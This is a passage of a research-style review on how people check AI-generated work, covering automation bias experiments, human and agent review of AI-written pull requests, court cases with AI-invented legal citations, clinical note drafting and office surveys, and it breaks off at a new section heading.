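*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how strong this tendency can be. Students in a simple flight simulation had an automated aid that told them how to respond to gauges and a map. They knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid sometimes made mistakes. Even so, they followed the aid in an average of 3.92 of the 6 cases where the instruments contradicted it.

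Blind faith doesn't easily explain this, because the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Nor does the effort of checking, since the instruments were on the same screen and took only a glance to check. But the students also had to keep a symbol on a moving target, and the aid let them respond without looking away for long.

Accountability has had mixed effects on this kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research has examined accountability in work with automation.

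Experienced pilots responded differently. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights, and making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

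Pilots already answer for the safety of their flights, while students in a laboratory usually have less to answer for, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little for the pilots. Personality could also explain the link between feeling accountable and double-checking, since conscientious pilots might do more of both. The link is still one of the few results in this area about checking itself, and it suggests that the consultant's own sense of responsibility may matter more than a manager's reminder.

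### The same answer used for different purposes

If people respond to stakes, they should check AI output more carefully in fields where errors do more harm. Blanchard and colleagues looked for evidence of this in their review, distinguishing skepticism prompted by the output, such as an implausible figure, from skepticism prompted by the type of content, such as medical guidance or the terms of a policy. None of the studies they reviewed compared types of content within one experiment. If every question in a study is medical, the results can't show whether the subject made people more careful.

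A study comparing medical advice with travel tips would be a start, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the stakes. AI may make more mistakes in one field, and people may know more about one or find its answers easier to look up. Blanchard and colleagues' definition covers both more error-prone content and higher-stakes content, which the formula treats as separate reasons to check.

A better test would keep the text the same and change only its purpose, as in the earlier proposal to compare an internal note with a client's filing. People would get the same AI-written paragraph about a tax rule, with a link to the official text. If more people opened the link when the paragraph was for the filing, the higher stakes would be the likely reason.

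Varying both the stakes and the stated production time would test effort matching where it matters most. People might check a 20-second paragraph less than a three-hour one for an internal note, but check both thoroughly for a client. Effort matching would then do little harm. It would be much more serious if people still under-checked the 20-second paragraph when a client's money depended on it.

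### When someone else bears the loss

In all the payment experiments described here, participants lost their own money if they were wrong. At work, a client or patient may bear most of the loss instead, which gives the user less reason to check. A consultant who cares about her client may still check thoroughly.

Her employer's incentives may further weaken her response to higher stakes. In an essay on AI in organisations, Fahn and Li argue that firms reward visible work, such as the number of documents a person produces or the slides they submit. AI makes this work easy to produce, while checking remains slow and mostly invisible. People who respond sensibly to these rewards will therefore check too little, even if they aren't lazy and don't misjudge the AI.

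In the formula, rewards for output raise the value of the consultant's time elsewhere. Suppose a minute spent on the next memo is worth $4 to her instead of $1.33, and she bears $1,000 of the loss. Her best checking time then falls from 20 minutes to 9, and the chance that the memo goes out wrong rises from 1.3% to 4%, even though the client's possible loss hasn't changed.

An AI checker may not solve the problem either. Fahn and Li cite evidence that people examine work less carefully when an algorithm has already checked it. This is reasonable if the algorithm removes errors. But if it catches fewer than the consultant assumes, she will check too little, and the work may end up worse than it would have been without the AI checker.

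Sometimes the organisation does bear the loss. Fahn and Li report that Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that contained apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that didn't exist. Blanchard and colleagues cite a case where a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. Such cases give organisations a reason to want more checking, but the employee who decides whether to open the sources may not share it unless the employer passes on some of the loss or rewards the work.

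Fahn and Li suggest that firms should treat catching a subtle error as a path to promotion. A reward for each error caught works like higher stakes for the person checking. If the reward were worth $1,000 to the consultant, her best checking time would rise from 20 minutes to 27. But she would earn it only when the memo contained an error, so she would have less reason to write a careful prompt. A firm could reduce this problem by having someone else check the memo, or by rewarding thorough checks whether or not they find anything.

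How strongly people respond to losses that fall on others is uncertain. An experimenter could find out by letting some participants earn a bonus for themselves and others earn the same amount for a stranger, then comparing how many sources each group opened. If those working for a stranger checked just as much, employers would have less need to penalize staff for errors and could focus on giving them time to check.

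## How AI-written code is checked

Programmers leave better evidence of their checking than the consultant does, because nobody records which figures she looks up before she sends her memo. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's shared code. In code review, other people read the proposal, comment on particular lines, and approve it or ask for corrections before someone merges it into the project.

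Code-hosting sites such as GitHub record who made each comment and approval and when, and anyone can read these records if the project is public. Coding agents, which write and submit changes largely by themselves, often leave a username or label on their pull requests that identifies them. Researchers can therefore compare how people treat agent-written and human-written code within the same project.

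Code review records show what reviewers wrote, which is only a rough guide to what they checked. One reviewer may run the code on her own computer, find nothing wrong and write nothing, while another may object to a variable's name without looking for errors.

### Requests with no recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. They found no recorded review for 20,621 of them (61.4%). Only AI agents reviewed another 7,625 (22.7%), and humans took part in reviewing the remaining 5,350 (15.9%). Both humans and agents commented on 4,034 of the 12,975 reviewed requests (31.1%). The paper's text gives this share as 40.34%, apparently a misprint.

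A review by an AI agent may not be an independent check. Zhong, Noei and colleagues collected review conversations from 300 projects for *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) and found 928 that began with an agent commenting on agent-written code. In 94% of them, the agent was commenting on its own code.

The totals also depend heavily on the choice of projects. Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written requests in projects that had both.

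| Recorded review | All agent-written requests (33,596) | Agent-written, shared projects (9,616) | Human-written, shared projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Humans and AI agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Humans only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the shared projects, humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The low overall figure comes mainly from the other projects, where 74% of agent-written requests had no recorded review. Some of those projects may have only one developer, with nobody else to ask for a review.

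About 26% of human reviewers' comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% for human-written code. Reviewers wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent-written requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones, not counting these instructions and other automated commands. This gap is hard to interpret because an instruction to fix a fault may follow a careful check, and the remaining comments include brief ones such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

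Duma and colleagues counted a request as unreviewed if nobody had commented on it, even if someone had approved it. By that measure, 61% of the requests were unreviewed, but the share that nobody looked at is probably much lower. The developer who gave the agent its task may have read the code before submitting it, or approved each of the agent's steps as it worked. Automated tests may also have caught errors.

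### Faster merges and conflicting counts

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied a different collection of public projects and found that developers merged agent-written requests several times faster than human-written ones. Developers also discussed them less, both in total and per changed line. Zhong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about discussion. Among their 278,790 conversations, those with human reviewers had 11.8% more comments when an agent had written the code than when a human had.

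The 11.8% figure is narrower than it sounds. Agents started more than half of the conversations, and only 6,519 began with a human commenting on agent-written code. Human reviews of human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% difference is about a fifth of a comment. The comment count also includes the agents' own replies. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and later replied that it couldn't. Extra rounds can come from an agent's failures like this one rather than from closer reading.

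Zhong and colleagues also studied only code that someone had commented on. A project might merge most agent-written requests without comment and discuss at length the few that look wrong. That would produce less discussion overall but longer conversations, which is what the two papers found.

The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent-written requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who ran the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. She should count as a checker in a test of effort matching, because she is deciding whether to use code she didn't write, but not for a project that wants someone besides her to check the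 code.

Estimates of how much human-written code goes unreviewed vary widely. Duma and colleagues found that 69% of human-written requests had no human review, while Agarwal and colleagues put the figure at about 14% of merged requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public projects by AI developers, implies about 20%. A percentage for AI-written code is therefore hard to interpret without a figure for human-written code from the same study.

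### Small changes, easy tasks and one busy agent

Quick merges would make sense if agents' changes were easier to check or less likely to be wrong. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that developers merged 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests within a minute. These changed a median of 68 lines, compared with 104 for the rest. Size may therefore explain some of the speed, but whether it explains the difference between agents and humans is less clear, because Agarwal and colleagues cite conflicting findings on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's.

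Agents may also get easier work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that agents in popular Python projects mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks. It also compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with 2,275 from humans. The agents' code was about as likely as the humans' to introduce bugs, or less likely. If the error rates are similar, then under the formula there is no reason to check agents' code for longer. But the projects had already accepted all of these requests, and careful review may have kept out the worst ones.

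The agents differ from one another far more than this.

| Agent | Merged within a minute | Merged eventually, Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 42.9% | 90% |
| Claude | 2.9% | 76% |
| Devin | 1.0% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.1% | 69% |

The quick-merge figures come from Dao and colleagues. The other column is based on counts by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues and covers only requests that projects had merged or rejected.

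Codex wrote about two-thirds of the pull requests that Dao and colleagues studied, but about 98% of the ones that were merged within a minute. People may give Codex simpler jobs, or they may read its code before they open a pull request, in which case their review isn't recorded. Either way, the average for "AI code" is largely an average for Codex. Duma and colleagues used the same public collection of pull requests, AIDev, so their results are not independent of Dao and colleagues'.

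In the AI developers' projects, people other than the author formally reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others. The gap was typically 8 percentage points, but it disappeared when *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that the gap came from a minority of people who submitted a great deal of AI-written code. For "fleet operators", at the most automated end of the scale, the review rate fell below 30%, possibly because their reviewers had more code than they could read.

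### Whether reviewers relax with experience

Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agent-written pull requests without human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% they found for human-written code.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found signs of the reverse. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the AIDev collection, 11,429 reviews in total.

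| Measure | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Both trends could be real. Projects may have started to review more agent-written requests while experienced reviewers spent less effort on each one.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains their results best, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. Smaller changes can't explain the trend, because the size of the requests stayed about the same. But a reviewer who found fewer faults would also approve more and comment less, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, as it may well have in 2025.

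The typical wait between a request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. If queues had grown, reviewers had good reason to spend less time on each request. But they should then have rushed their reviews of human-written code too, and the approval rate for human-written requests in the same projects fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June.

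Agents produced code quickly throughout, so effort matching alone can't explain why reviewers changed. Complacency can, and so can a justified increase in trust.

### What reviewers say about AI code

In a 2026 survey by Sonar, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% said they always checked it. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in publicising this gap. The two answers are also compatible, since a developer may reasonably skip the check on a script she will use only once.

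People who review others' pull requests say they are stricter with AI-written ones. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 reviewers matching questions about human-written and AI-written requests in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. These appear to be the same people whose views on effort and teaching came up earlier, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

| Reported practice | Human-written code | AI-written code |
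|---|---|---|
| Would block a change if part of it couldn't be verified in time | 19% | 44% |
| Treat tests of the risky behaviour as enough to approve | 41% | 24% |
| Treat their own reasoning through the critical cases as enough | 29% | 55% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52% | 65% |
| Rewrite part of the logic to verify it | 11% | 21% |

Overall, 61% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written code, which is again evidence against effort matching. The researchers recruited some respondents from projects in the AIDev collection but did not compare these respondents' answers with their actual reviews.

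Many reviewers said AI code is hard to judge because it looks right. Among 158 people who found AI code harder to approve than human code, 29% mentioned code that was plausible but wrong, and 27% mentioned the size or number of changes. Agarwal and colleagues found similar complaints when they used AI to sort 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, mostly about code review. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Others said they had learned to read AI code line by line, as they would the work of an overconfident junior colleague.

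Another writer described an engineer who reviews 200 AI-written requests in a sprint, a fixed period of work that often lasts two weeks. Even if she spent all 80 hours reviewing, she would have only 24 minutes for each request. The writer concluded that such engineers are "skimming, not reading". These accounts can suggest causes, but some come from companies that sell review tools, and Agarwal and colleagues offer their theory for others to test.

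*Plausible Is Not Enough*, by Singh and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Labelling the revision as written by a human or by an AI made no clear difference. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. They may have checked less because checking was harder, or checked just as much and missed the errors. In a smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues, people who knew that an AI had written the code did more of some kinds of checking. Neither result supports effort matching, but the evidence is limited because an AI label also affects trust and is a poor substitute for telling people how long the code took to produce.

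### Resentment and refusal

Reviewers also resent requests that took the sender little effort. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, discussed earlier, Rahman and colleagues found that 43% of the 128 usable answers about effort described strain or frustration at having to do the sender's work. One person wrote that "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour," the exchange is unfair and can't last. This comparison resembles the one behind relative thinking, which makes a long check seem excessive after a short job.

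Resentment seems to affect whether reviewers start a review. When asked what would make them postpone or skip an AI-written request, 65% chose a vague, generic description and 51% chose a very large change that the sender had not split up. Two-thirds wanted the automated tests to pass before they started. Only 19% said they applied the same requirements for starting a review no matter who had written the code.

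A reviewer who refuses to read a careless request may be matching her effort to the sender's, but this does little harm if the code stays out of the project. If the consultant skips checking her memo because it took 20 seconds to write, however, she will probably send it anyway. Matching effort is dangerous only when people use work they haven't checked, so researchers need to record whether the code was used as well as how closely anyone read it.

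### Scientists checking code for themselves

Scientists often write code for their own research without needing a reviewer's approval. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly from people at US universities. Each person described one task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable.

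| What people reported doing | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a graph or other image | 16.2% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

Running code takes little effort and quickly reveals some errors, which may be why scientists so often check code this way. But code can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong average. Running it verifies the result only if the scientist has something to compare the result with, such as a known answer or a clear expectation, and in exploratory research she may have neither.

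The low figures for tests and colleagues partly reflect scientists' usual habits. Only 29% said they regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, and 34% said they regularly used code review. People may also have left out checks that seemed too obvious to mention, since the survey question was open-ended.

In the survey, scientists' confidence in their evaluation of AI-written code wasn't reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task without it. A supervisor therefore can't tell from a scientist's confidence whether anyone has tested the code. Coding errors have forced researchers to retract published findings in health care and public policy, but the survey didn't record what would have happened if the code each scientist described had been wrong.

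### Security code and documentation

If reviewers check riskier changes more carefully, they should examine a change to a login system more closely than a correction to the instructions. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers rated how likely they were to accept different kinds of changes without asking for more explanation if the automated tests had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

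| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new features | 12% | 8% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The type of change affected acceptance more than who had written it. For AI-written code, acceptance was 62 points lower for security changes than for documentation changes, while the largest gap between human-written and AI-written changes of the same type was 33 points. That gap may exaggerate the effect of authorship, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

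Difficulty could explain much of this pattern, even though it looks like a response to stakes. Reviewers were almost as cautious about complex features as about security, even though many features could fail without serious harm. Complex code is more likely to contain errors, and those errors are harder to find. Asking the sender to explain also shifts some of the checking work to the sender, so reviewers who want to save effort might ask most often when code is hard to check.

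None of these studies relates how thoroughly developers actually reviewed code to how much damage a failure would do. Dao and colleagues come closest, finding that 7.1% of requests merged within a minute changed critical configuration files, compared with 18.4% of the rest. Developers may have taken longer over these files because an error in them could do more damage. But the quick requests were also smaller and nearly all came from Codex, and merge time doesn't show how closely anyone read the code.

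Like other logs of everyday work, these records can't separate the three hypotheses. They also omit the most important fact for testing effort matching, which is how long the reviewer thought the code had taken to produce. Comparing agents with humans doesn't solve this, because the two also differ in how much reviewers trust them, how accountable they are and which tasks they do.

Researchers could learn more by comparing changes of similar size and difficulty made by the same agent in the same project, and by logging how long reviewers kept each file open and whether they ran the code. If reviewers spent longer on login code than on documentation, the higher stakes of login code would be a plausible reason, unless a project rule required the extra review. Researchers would still have to vary the stated production time themselves to test whether reviewers match their effort to it, because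 agents may take longer over harder problems.

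## How AI drafts are checked in law, medicine and office work

Lawyers, doctors and consultants can't test an AI draft by running it, as programmers can with code, so they have to compare it with a source such as a published judgment, a patient's record or an official text. If they don't, an error can lose a client's case or harm a patient. If people check more carefully when more is at stake, they should check these drafts thoroughly. Frequent failures to do so would be strong evidence against that idea, but the failures that become public are a poor guide to how often they happen.

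### Citations that anyone could look up

The best-documented failures are court filings that cite cases an AI made up. They are striking because legal citations are easy to check. "908 F.3d 49", for example, refers to page 49 of volume 908 in a series of federal appeal decisions, and anyone with access to a legal database can check within about a minute whether the case is there.

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to a guide by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

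The database held 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. It grew by about five cases a day between those dates, though some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October.

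Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. In the US entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports a similar split in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which covers 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents. People representing themselves account for 64% of these, and lawyers and law firms for 18%.

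People who represent themselves lose their own case if a citation is false, so if they fail to check, it isn't because someone else will bear the loss. They may not know that AI invents cases, or they may find it harder than lawyers do to look up a case and understand it. But these figures don't show that they make such errors more often than lawyers, as Lee points out about his own collection.

### Fourteen cases that did not exist

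In June 2025, the New York lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court to dismiss a claim against his client, Affable Avenue. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued Affable and others over trademark infringement and the sale of stolen goods. Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes what happened next in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

Feldman filed his brief on 20 June. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant in the same suit, emailed him a list of its errors. At least 13 of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. MacMull asked him to withdraw the brief and explain why to the court.

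Feldman replied that he had been unable to verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription. He also asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused and reported the errors to the court on 26 June.

When the judge asked for an explanation, Feldman sent a letter comparing lawyers to the scribes of ancient libraries. It included a quotation attributed to *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 case about citations that ChatGPT had invented, but the words came from an article about the case. On 18 July the judge told Feldman in writing that new technology did not excuse him from verifying that the cases he cited were real.

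Three weeks later he submitted another brief, which cited two more decisions that did not exist. One citation led to a page in a criminal appeal, and the other to a dispute about the legal definition of a pet shop. The case he needed was already in several earlier filings, including one of his own.

Feldman testified on 22 August that he hadn't had time to visit a law library, where he could have used the main legal databases. He had searched with Google and with vLex, a research tool that uses some AI, and had then put the first brief through three rounds of AI review. He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself. When the judge said that a quarter of his cases were invented, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

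By his own account, Feldman put effort into review. But an AI review verifies a citation only if the tool compares it with the published decision, and he didn't check whether the results were right. He blamed the automated review for introducing some of the errors. Failla didn't believe him, and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had failed to verify them.

The judge doubted much of the lawyer's testimony, so it is weak evidence of why he didn't check. The order of events is better evidence, because he filed the last false citation after a written warning, when he knew that the court was examining his work and could punish him. One lawyer's behaviour can't refute the hypothesis that people generally check more when more is at stake, but it shows that a serious and obvious risk is sometimes not enough to make someone check.

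In February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. The client therefore bore the largest loss. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remaining remedy is probably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

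Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false AI citations. The lawyer appears to be Feldman, in the Flycatcher suit, because the same judge had already ended his case over the citations.

### What it would have cost to check

Suppose, for illustration, that looking up each of the 60 citations takes a minute and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking that every case exists then costs $300. If the check could save the lawyer from a $39,000 bill, it is worth doing whenever the chance of such a bill is above about 1 in 130.

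Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. For a penalty of that size, checking is worth the time only if the chance of being caught with a fake citation is above one in ten. A lawyer who considered only the usual fine might therefore be right to send a brief unchecked. But the client's case and the lawyer's reputation are also at risk, and they easily justify an hour of looking up citations.

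The penalties also depend on what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A lawyer who expects to apologise promptly may therefore worry little about being penalised for not checking. Charlotin said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* that some lawyers who submit false citations still win because they were right on the merits. Even then, the opposing side and the court have wasted time and money on cases that don't exist, as a New York judge complained in a ruling AFP describes.

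Looking up a citation won't reveal every error. To catch an invented quotation, the lawyer has to search the text of the decision, which takes a little longer. To find out whether a real case supports the argument, she has to read it. US courts expect lawyers to read the cases they cite, but reading 60 decisions for ten minutes each would take ten hours and cost $3,000 at the same rate. The effort of checking could therefore explain why lawyers misdescribe real cases, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they cite cases that don't exist.

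### Witnesses who never testified

Lawyers can fail to check facts as well as citations. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, used ChatGPT to prepare an appeal for a client convicted of murder. The brief contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that four of the witnesses did not exist and that the brief also attributed false testimony to three real people. Aarons admitted that he hadn't verified the facts or the law before he signed and filed the brief. He could have checked the names against the trial record.

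Aarons told the court he had assumed ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings". If he believed that, he would have seen little point in checking, even with a client's freedom at stake, and effort matching isn't needed to explain his neglect. But he was defending himself when he said this, and one of the justices found his ignorance hard to accept, remarking that even a 13-year-old nephew knew about hallucinations.

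In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 and barred him from appearing before it until any disciplinary proceedings were over. It also struck out all the briefs in the appeal, and the public defenders it appointed for his client now have to file new ones. The client had no chance to prevent this delay because Aarons hadn't told him about the unverified brief or the proceedings that followed.

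### Why a count of failures is not a rate

The number of cases, more than 2,000, depends on how many AI-assisted documents people file, how often the drafts contain invented material, how often people miss it, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Only the third factor concerns checking, so the total alone does not show that lawyers and litigants seldom check AI output. The table shows two imaginary court systems that would produce the same number of cases.

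| | Most errors caught before filing | No errors caught before filing |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation (1%) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Filed with the invented citation still there | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded in a court decision (half) | 500 | 500 |

People catch nine out of ten faulty drafts in the first system and none in the second. Charlotin's count could fit either system, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people file in real courts.

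Growth in the count is just as ambiguous. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that lawyers continue to file invented citations despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. This suggests that knowing the risks isn't enough for some lawyers. But if the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while lawyers became half as likely to miss an invented citation, the count would still rise by half. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented cases.

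The database includes only filings in which an AI invented something and a court noticed. It leaves out unchecked filings that happened to be correct and those in which a lawyer checked and found the error, so it can't show whether people check important filings more than minor ones. To test that, researchers would need a sample of AI-assisted filings with different amounts at stake, including those that caused no trouble.

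These cases also can't show whether people checked less because the AI was fast. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 466 don't identify the AI tool, let alone how long it took. Of the 117 that do, 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Some lawyers may have checked less because they trusted a specialised tool, but the count can't show this either.

### Notes that doctors edit

Unlike court decisions, which record errors that people missed, many studies of medical drafts record only the changes that people made.

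Some doctors now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. *For the record*, a review of this technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that the software took about a minute to draft a note for a 15-minute appointment. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. The two figures come from different studies, but they suggest that clinicians are willing to spend several times longer on a note than the software did. Effort matching doesn't predict a particular ratio, so these figures don't refute it, but they make it less likely that people always check quick drafts only briefly.

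The review also reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. So people can catch most errors when they check a draft for a purpose that matters. Speech recognition is easier to check than generative AI, however, because it mostly transcribes speech, and a misheard drug name may look obviously wrong.

A doctor who was at the appointment can compare the draft with her own memory of what the patient said, an advantage the consultant with her memo doesn't have. Her memory provides an independent check, at least while it is fresh, but it works less well for omissions, such as a missing allergy, which *For the record* describes as particularly hard to spot.

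Replies to patients' messages are harder to check, since the doctor may have to open the patient's record to see whether the draft is right. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* reports that message volume rose by 157% when the COVID-19 pandemic began and has stayed high. Answering messages often extends the working day. A doctor with a full inbox has less time to check each draft against the record, just as a consultant with a queue of memos has less time to check each memo.

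*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. The drafts were usually longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. Many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work, but measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

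Near-universal editing doesn't necessarily show careful checking, because the studies commonly measured how much of the text clinicians changed. A doctor who shortens a reply and softens its tone without noticing that it recommends the wrong dose would seem more careful in these data than one who looks up the dose, finds that it is correct, and sends the draft unchanged. Low use of the drafts is also ambiguous, because clinicians may reject a reply for its style without checking its content.

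A better measure is how many known errors doctors leave in the messages they send. Researchers can plant errors in simulated drafts, such as outdated advice or a missed warning sign, and record whether doctors correct them, leave them in or discard the draft. They should also record whether the doctor opened the patient's chart, because a doctor who reads the chart and misses the problem needs different help from one who never opens it. In real practice, an uncorrected error would harm the patient first and most seriously.

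### Office workers who check too little and correct too much

Surveys of office work seem to conflict. In October 2026, the technology site TechRadar published *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (Cawley, 2026). Ten days later it published *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026), whose headline adds that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them. The KPMG and University of Melbourne study supports the second headline, since 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without verifying it. The BetterUp survey lends some support to the first, because each piece of careless AI work took its recipient an average of two hours to resolve.

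The complaints that people check AI work too little and that they spend too long correcting it can both be true, partly because they can apply to different people. If a manager passes on an AI report without reading it, a colleague may have to spend two hours fixing what the manager should have checked. A survey of both would record unverified output and long hours of correction, but the colleague would be the one who lost the time.

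They can also come from the same person. Suppose the consultant receives 20 AI memos in a week. Three have obvious faults, such as a broken table or another client's name, and she spends 40 minutes repairing each. The other 17 look fine, so she sends them after a glance. She can truthfully say that she spent two hours correcting AI output and that she relied on most of it without checking. At the one-in-ten error rate assumed earlier, one or two of those 17 memos contain a serious error.

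As with workslop, the hours spent on corrections go only to the faults that people notice. This work may even reduce checking, if two hours of repairs leave the consultant less time to check the memos that look finished.

The task also matters. An accountant may check every figure in a client's accounts but not check the agenda for a staff meeting. She could be included in the 66% because of the agenda, though the survey result would make it seem that she had neglected the accounts.

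Questions about attitudes are even less informative about whether people check AI drafts. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of workers still put human judgment first. A worker who holds that view can read a draft and judge it plausible without opening a source.

Whether checking an AI draft wipes out the time saved depends on how much of the draft has to be redone. On the GDPval tasks described earlier, reviewing a draft took experts about a quarter as long as doing the work by hand. In the *Futurism* article *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Joe Wilkins (2026) cites an analysis in which people who checked their AI work lost more time than people who didn't use AI. Wilkins calls the technology "more trouble than it's worth", which goes too far as a general claim.

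Consulting firms, which sell their reports as expert work, make the same mistakes. Deloitte Australia's government report, mentioned earlier, cited papers that don't exist. Deloitte could have found this out without understanding the subject by looking up each paper, as Feldman could have looked up his cases. Deloitte's refund covered part of the government's loss, but the government still couldn't be sure which parts of the advice it had paid for rested on real research.

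A better survey would cover the last AI draft each worker used instead of their general habits. Workers could report which sources they opened, how long they spent checking and how long correcting, what the consequences of an error would have been, and who would have borne them. If researchers also asked how long the AI had seemed to take, they could compare all three hypotheses in ordinary work. Memory would still be unreliable, but people can probably remember whether they opened a source this morning better than they can judge how careful they usually are.

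## Delays and required steps before accepting AI output

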